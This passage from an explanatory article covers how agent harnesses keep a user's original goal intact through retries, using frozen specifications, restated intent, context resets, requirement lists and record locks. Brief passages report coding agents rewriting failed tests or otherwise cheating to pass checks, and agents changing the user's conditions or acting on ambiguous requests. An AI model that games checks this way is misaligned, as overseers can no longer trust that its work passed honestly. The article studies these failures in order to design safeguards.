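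The more basic limit is that some actions cannot be undone. The paper calls a write irreversible if the agent has no operation that restores the previous state using the information it has at that moment. By this definition, a canceled subscription may be reversible if the service can reinstate it and the agent still knows the old plan's details, but not if those details are lost. An email is irreversible, because a correction leaves the first message in customer A's inbox. Whether the store credit is reversible depends on whether she has spent it. None of the recovery tests included a write, so the study's only measure of how well a model sorts writes into reversible and irreversible was another model's grades. With training, the Granite model's grade for this task rose only from 0.72 to 0.78 out of 1, while its grade for recognizing drifted steps rose from 0.66 to 0.95.

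## What keeps the original goal in force while work is regenerated?

A change of meaning is hard to undo once a payment or an email has gone out, so it is better to prevent the change. To preserve the meaning when a model rewrites a request, plan or document, developers have proposed having the harness keep the goal unchanged for the length of the loop, repeat it to the model, clear away failed attempts, or keep a list of what the user currently wants. These measures address different ways the goal can be lost, and any of them can also preserve a mistake.

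### Freezing the specification

A repair loop can lose the original goal if the agent can edit the document that defines it. The agent can then make a failing attempt pass by weakening the document, much as some coding agents rewrote the tests they had failed.

*A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) describes a system that keeps the original goal fixed during repairs. A model writes software from a detailed specification, and 28 automatic checks, called gates, decide whether the result is acceptable. When a repair loop starts, the system locks the specification, the version of the underlying software framework and the rules behind the gates until the loop ends. If a gate rejects correct code, a person has to approve a correction to the gate, and the agent may not change the code to satisfy it. If the number of violations hasn't fallen for three rounds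 in a row, the loop stops and a person takes over.

The argument for freezing is that fixing faults one at a time works only if the conditions stay the same. If the schema for customer A's refund changed between the second and third attempts, a field the model had just corrected could become wrong again.

However, a frozen specification has no effect unless the model is reading it, and the rules it read at the start may have dropped out of its context by the time it makes a repair. Each error report therefore points to the rule the code broke and tells the model to reread it. Chen and Cheng don't rely on that instruction. Early in the project they had only prompts and sample code, and the same violations kept coming back until they added gates.

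Their evidence comes from one project, the server side of a project-management application, which they rebuilt from empty folders several times. The latest rebuild of each of its four parts passed every gate and every test, about 1,300 tests in all. But every repair loop froze its inputs, so there is no comparison with loops that didn't. ImpossibleBench offers better evidence for one part of the idea, because making tests read-only stopped agents from tampering with them, though not from cheating in other ways.

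Freezing a specification protects it even if it is wrong. Chen and Cheng also point out that their model writes both the program and its tests, so an incorrect program can pass if the model misreads the specification the same way both times. No gate can establish that the specification describes what people need. In their project, one person, who was also the main author of the rules and the subject expert, made that judgment.

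### Restating the goal near the end of the context

A repair loop can also leave the goal unchanged but bury it under failed attempts and error messages.

*The Importance of Being Idempotent*, a practitioner's essay, proposes "intent-pinning", which means putting the original objective back into the conversation at regular intervals as a new message. The essay describes this as a control loop in which the harness measures how far the agent's current work is from the objective and restates the objective when the distance grows. If restating it stops helping, the agent replans. If replanning doesn't help either, the harness halts the run and calls a person.

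The essay reports no measurements. It notes that a model may treat a fixed reminder as boilerplate, and that the interval is hard to choose because rare reminders come too late and frequent ones fill the context. For the control loop, the essay suggests measuring the distance by similarity of meaning, which Frias found nearly useless for small changes such as 40 becoming 400. A reminder at fixed points, such as before every retry, doesn't depend on that measurement.

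In *ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which the essay names as the nearest earlier work, the model writes a complete list of subtasks, carries out the first and then revises the rest. If a subtask is too large for one action, the model breaks it down in the same way. Whenever the model finishes or fails a subtask, the harness puts the parent plan back at the end of the context, including the latest reasoning and the remaining steps.

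They compared ReCAP with ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting:

| Tasks | Model | ReAct | ReCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cooking, each action finishes at once | GPT-4o | 38% | 70% |
| Simulated cooking, some actions take time | GPT-4o | 24% | 53% |
| Short household tasks | GPT-4o | 84% | 91% |
| Checking factual claims | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 63.5% |
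| Software repairs | GPT-4.1 | 39.6% | 44.8% |

ReCAP helped most on long tasks. In one cooking task, a lettuce was on the cutting board the agent needed for an onion. The ReAct agent kept stacking the onion on the lettuce and taking it off, while the ReCAP agent moved the lettuce to a table and continued. But ReCAP cost about three times as much on the household tasks, $118 instead of $38 for the full set.

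These results don't show how much of the gain came from the reminders, because no version of ReCAP in the study left them out. On one recipe, removing the earlier reasoning from the reminders lowered the success rate from 80% to 55%, while limiting how finely the model could divide the task lowered it to 10% or zero. The model also got only one attempt at each task, although actions could fail within that attempt. ReCAP's reminders repeat the model's latest plan, which the model revises after every step. If a revision drops the condition about customer A's subscription, later reminders will omit it too. A reminder of a user's request should therefore quote the employee's own words.

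*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests restatement more directly. An agent attempted 100 simulated service tasks, such as deliveries and travel bookings. Its average score was 0.70 out of 1 when it received the final request directly, and 0.59 when the simulated user arrived at that request by revising earlier ones. When the user also repeated the final request in full at the end of the conversation, the average was 0.72, so the restatement made up for the whole loss. But the share of tasks with a perfect score was 19% in all three conditions. The test used one model, Qwen3.5-122B, and its revised requests differ from an ordinary retry, where the user doesn't change the request.

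A restatement of the goal can also add what the user left unsaid. In LIMBO, an instruction to perform every action exactly once roughly halved the duplicates for faults that a check could resolve. A reminder of the refund should therefore include "once", even though the employee never wrote it.

### Restoring the context before each attempt

Failed attempts that remain in the context can weaken the effect of a reminder. The alternative is to remove those attempts. *GoalLoop*, a documentation page for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes a retry loop in which a function or a second model checks each response. If the response fails, the harness adds the feedback to the conversation and calls the agent again. By default, the agent sees all its earlier attempts, but a developer can have the harness restore the messages, instructions and model state from just before the first model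 call. The agent then sees only the original input and the latest feedback.

This option makes every rewrite start from the original request, so a word dropped from one draft can return in the next. It also removes the failed outputs that Gumaan's small models tended to copy. The documentation recommends it for cases where earlier attempts would confuse the model, but gives no test results. Evidence for fresh starts in general is mixed, as an earlier section explained.

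Passing on only the latest feedback can lead the model to repeat earlier mistakes. Suppose a check rejects customer A's refund request because the invoice number is missing. The second attempt includes the number but has the amount in the wrong format. The third attempt starts from only the original message and the feedback about the amount, so the model may leave out the invoice number again. A checking function can avoid this by returning every requirement that any attempt has failed.

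The reset is more dangerous for an agent that acts before the check runs. In this loop, the check runs after the agent's response, when the agent may already have called its tools. Suppose the agent refunds customer A, writes her a confirmation that is too long, and fails a length check. The harness restores the earlier messages, which contain no trace of the refund, and the agent may pay her again. A restored checkpoint causes the same problem, and the same remedies apply here, a stored key and a log. The snapshot excludes the agent's separate store of saved values, so a developer could also keep a record of completed actions there, provided that the retry message includes it.

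The component's "goal" is whatever standard the developer sets, such as "at most 3 sentences", which may not be the user's goal. A loop can meet that standard without checking any of the employee's conditions.

A pattern description called *Retry with Structured Feedback* comes closer to the user's request because it recommends calling the agent again with the original specification, along with a report of which criteria failed, what the check expected and what it received. It allows one retry in most cases and rarely more than two, after which a person examines the reports from both failures. It also advises against retrying when the specification is at fault, because the same failure will recur. This advice is not based on an experiment, although the low retry limit is consistent with the measured gains from repair.

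### Keeping a list of active requirements

All these methods assume that the user still wants what they originally requested. If the employee writes "make it 50" after the first attempt fails, a harness that restores the original message will set the amount back to 40 dollars.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues built a benchmark, IntentFlux, to measure how well models keep up with such changes. They break a task with a known answer into separate requirements and turn it into a conversation in which a simulated user adds requirements, replaces some and withdraws others. The user gives some plausible alternative values and later corrects them, and also adds extra constraints and later drops them. The researchers kept an extra constraint only if obeying it would change the grade, so a model that acts on outdated information can lose marks.

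Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, got full marks on 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final request in one message, but on only 18% to 26% in the conversations with the most changes. The length of the conversations explains little of this drop. In a separate comparison using Qwen3.5-122B, the average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.47 for a conversation with changes, and 0.73 for an equally long conversation without changes.

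The researchers built StateForge to reduce the loss. After each user message, a second model updates a list of the requirements currently in force. It removes anything the user has replaced or withdrawn, and any conclusion that depended on it. The harness places the list just before the user's latest message. A final check of the answer's format can trigger another attempt.

| What the model received | Average score |
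|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.367 |
| A running summary of the conversation | 0.354 |
| A compacted conversation | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a perfectly accurate list | 0.549 |
| The final request alone, in one message | 0.778 |

StateForge raised the average by 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.171). Summaries helped little, possibly because a summary can keep both the old and new values without indicating which applies.

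In the last two rows, which are particularly relevant to retries, the model had a correct statement of what the user finally wanted, but it did much worse when the old conversation was still there. This suggests combining an accurate list with a context reset, so the model doesn't see the outdated material. The study didn't test this, because StateForge keeps the whole conversation.

The evidence that the list itself helps is weaker than the first result suggests. In a second set of runs, the researchers compared StateForge with two plain recaps that used as many model calls and tokens. StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps 0.403 and 0.441, differences small enough to be due to chance. A simple restatement of the current request may therefore work as well as a carefully maintained list.

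A bad list can hurt performance. When a model with 2 billion parameters maintained the list, the average score in the second round fell to 0.156, less than half of what the main model had scored in the first round without a list. When the model tracking the list had 9 billion parameters, the result was statistically indistinguishable from that of the largest tracker, which had 122 billion.

IntentFlux has no retries after failed attempts, so it doesn't measure how well a list preserves a goal through a repair loop. It does show that "frozen" needs a narrower meaning. The user should be able to change the list, but an error message, a tool's reply or the model's own new plan should not. For example, "Make it 50" from the user would change the amount, but an error or tool reply such as "refunds are unavailable while a subscription is active" would leave the list unchanged.

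### When the first reading was wrong

Keeping the goal fixed is harmful if the agent misunderstood it at the start. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested this with eight models on 200 simulated office workflows. In one workflow, the agent must find the Northwind Global account, add a note to it, change "its" renewal date and email "that account's owner". The records also contain a similarly named account, Northwind Labs.

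Agents that initially chose the right record later switched to a wrong one in 18% of workflows. The switching stopped after the researchers added a lock, which stores the first record the agent chooses and requires later steps to use it.

The second experiment tested the effect of a planted mistake. A line added to the history before the first step stated that the agent had already identified the record, and named the wrong one. If the method used a lock, the lock was set to the same wrong record. The table shows the results of 1,280 runs per method. In the last three rows, a resolver works out the record again from the user's original words before each action and corrects the agent if their answers differ.

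| Safeguard | Actions on the wrong record | Unnecessary questions | Fully correct workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Lock on the first record | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0% |
| The same model rereads the request | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| A small separate model rereads it | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |
| A program that knows the right record | 180 | 2,400 | 18.8% |

The lock tripled the number of wrong actions, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the number rose from 52 to 442. The lock did the most damage when one record led to another. For example, an agent wrongly locked to Northwind Labs also emailed that account's owner, and all its actions were consistent with that mistake.

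Part of this result follows from the design, as Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge, because a lock that starts on the wrong record can't produce a correct workflow. The first row is more informative because it shows that agents without a lock often escaped the planted error. The agents' instructions also told them not to switch records silently, which may have strengthened the lock.

Whether a lock is worth having depends on how often the first reading is wrong. In the planted runs, the lock added about 1.44 wrong actions per workflow. Suppose that each workflow in which an agent would otherwise have switched contains one wrong action. The lock then saves about 0.18 wrong actions per workflow that starts correctly. If q is the share of first readings that are wrong, the lock reduces wrong actions overall when

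0.18(1 − q) > 1.44q

This holds when q is below about 11%, which is a rough estimate because it combines two experiments and treats all wrong actions as equally bad. But it shows that a lock can be a good idea for requests that are easy to read and a bad one for others.

One way to answer the objection is to reread the user's original words. This cut wrong actions by 71% to 79%, using one extra model call per action in which the model saw only the user's phrase and the list of possible records. But it didn't make more workflows succeed, and mostly replaced wrong actions with questions, many of them unnecessary. The extra questions are usually worthwhile for a payment, but may not be for a note on an account.

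Rereading may also work less well on natural mistakes. The researchers chose the planted record without regard to how the model had read the request, so a second model had no particular reason to make the same error. But when an agent misreads a request, the wording is often the cause, and it can mislead the second model too.

The harness could also have the user confirm its interpretation of the request before locking it. The employee would see the account, the invoice number and the amount, and could correct them before the agent acts. None of these studies tested confirmation by a real user, but it is the only remedy when the request doesn't settle what the user meant. If customer A has two March invoices, a second model can only report the ambiguity. Agents don't reliably ask in such cases on their own. In 320 runs with requests that nobody could have resolved from the records, agents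 without a safeguard still took 571 actions.

A harness can also store the employee's sentence along with its interpretation. If the interpretation turns out to be wrong, the harness can still recover the goal from her words.

### Sorting failures before acting on them

Whether a retry threatens the goal also depends on whether it was the right response to the failure. Pan argues in *Replan, Don't Retry* that most tool errors in agents don't go away with time. If a calendar slot is taken, trying it again after 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds won't help. Pan sorts errors by whether they will clear by themselves and whether they concern the connection or the meaning of the request. Under this scheme, the agent should retry if a server is busy, make a new plan if a slot is taken, and turn to a person if a password is invalid. Pan suggests up to three retries per call and two new plans per turn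 before the agent hands over the problem.

The replanning prompt includes the original goal, but a new plan can still change the request. In Pan's example, an agent that finds a calendar conflict might propose another time, ask the user to choose, or invite different people. If the user wanted to meet two particular colleagues, inviting different people would solve the scheduling problem but defeat the purpose of the meeting. Customer A's store credit was the same kind of solution. Sorting therefore needs another rule. The agent may change how it reaches the goal, but it must stop and ask if every remaining route would break one of the user's conditions.

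| What has gone wrong | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A passing fault, or no clear answer | Resend the recorded request with its key | The payment service times out |
| An output that fails a check | Regenerate it from the original request and the failed requirements | The amount is in the wrong format |
| The world differs from the plan | Replan with the same conditions | The invoice search is down, but the order record has the number |
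| The request allows two readings | Have the user reword it | There are two March invoices |
| Every way on breaks a condition | Stop and ask | Only store credit is available |

Pan gives no experimental results for this scheme, and only parts of it have been tested elsewhere. Woo and colleagues' tests of error messages cover the choice between repeating, correcting and stopping, but only with tools that read information. Sorting an error wrongly is more serious with payments, because a timeout looks like a passing fault even when the payment has gone through. A tool may also report a misleading error, so the harness can't always sort by the error code alone.

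### The refund, step by step

The following procedure combines these measures. The last column shows how much support each step has.

| Step | What the harness does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Stores the employee's exact words and a list of conditions, and has a second model read the message separately | Rereading reduced planted errors in simulated tasks |
| 2. Confirm | Asks her about any disagreement or ambiguity | No direct test |
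| 3. Freeze | Lets only the employee change the conditions | Part of one software project, without a comparison |
| 4. Record | Stores each request and its key before sending it | Keys prevented most duplicates in simulated services |
| 5. Sort | Chooses between resending, regenerating, replanning and asking | Mostly practitioners' advice, with partial tests on read-only tools |
| 6. Restart clean | Gives the model her message, the conditions, all failed requirements and a record of completed actions | Fresh starts helped on short programming exercises, but this combination is untested |
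| 7. Compare | Checks each new request against the conditions before sending it | Follows from how the fields work, with no test on retries |
| 8. Stop | Hands over to a person after two regenerations or two new plans | Low limits fit the measured gains, but the exact numbers are advice |

Suppose the employee again writes, "refund customer A 40 dollars for the March invoice, email her, leave her subscription alone." The second model finds two March invoices, one for 40 dollars and one for 95. The harness prompts the employee to choose, and she picks the larger one because an item on it arrived broken. An agent that guessed from the amount would have picked the 40-dollar one. The harness then adds the invoice number and the word "once" to the conditions.

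The model first writes "40 dollars" in the amount field, and the schema rejects the request. The harness restores the starting context and adds the employee's message, the conditions and a note that the field takes a whole number of cents. The model then writes 4000. The harness converts this back to 40 dollars, finds that the amount matches, stores the request with a key and sends it.

The payment provider is temporarily unavailable. The harness resends the stored request with the same key and doesn't call the model, so the wording can't change. After three failures, it looks for another option. The only one is store credit, which breaks the condition that customer A gets a refund, so the agent stops and asks.

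The employee answers, "credit is fine, make it 50." Because the change comes from her, the harness updates both conditions and creates a new key for the credit. But the earlier refund requests may still be waiting in a queue, and the old key only prevents the service from paying the refund more than once. So before the agent issues the credit, it has to cancel the refund or confirm that it can no longer go through. If the payment service offers neither option, the employee has to decide whether to wait or risk customer A getting both. The agent writes the email last, using the record of what happened, and the harness checks that the subscription hasn't changed.

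The employee has answered at least two questions about a small refund, and she may wonder whether doing it herself would have been quicker. The harness could skip confirmation when both models agree and only one record fits, but the studies don't show how many misreadings this would let through.
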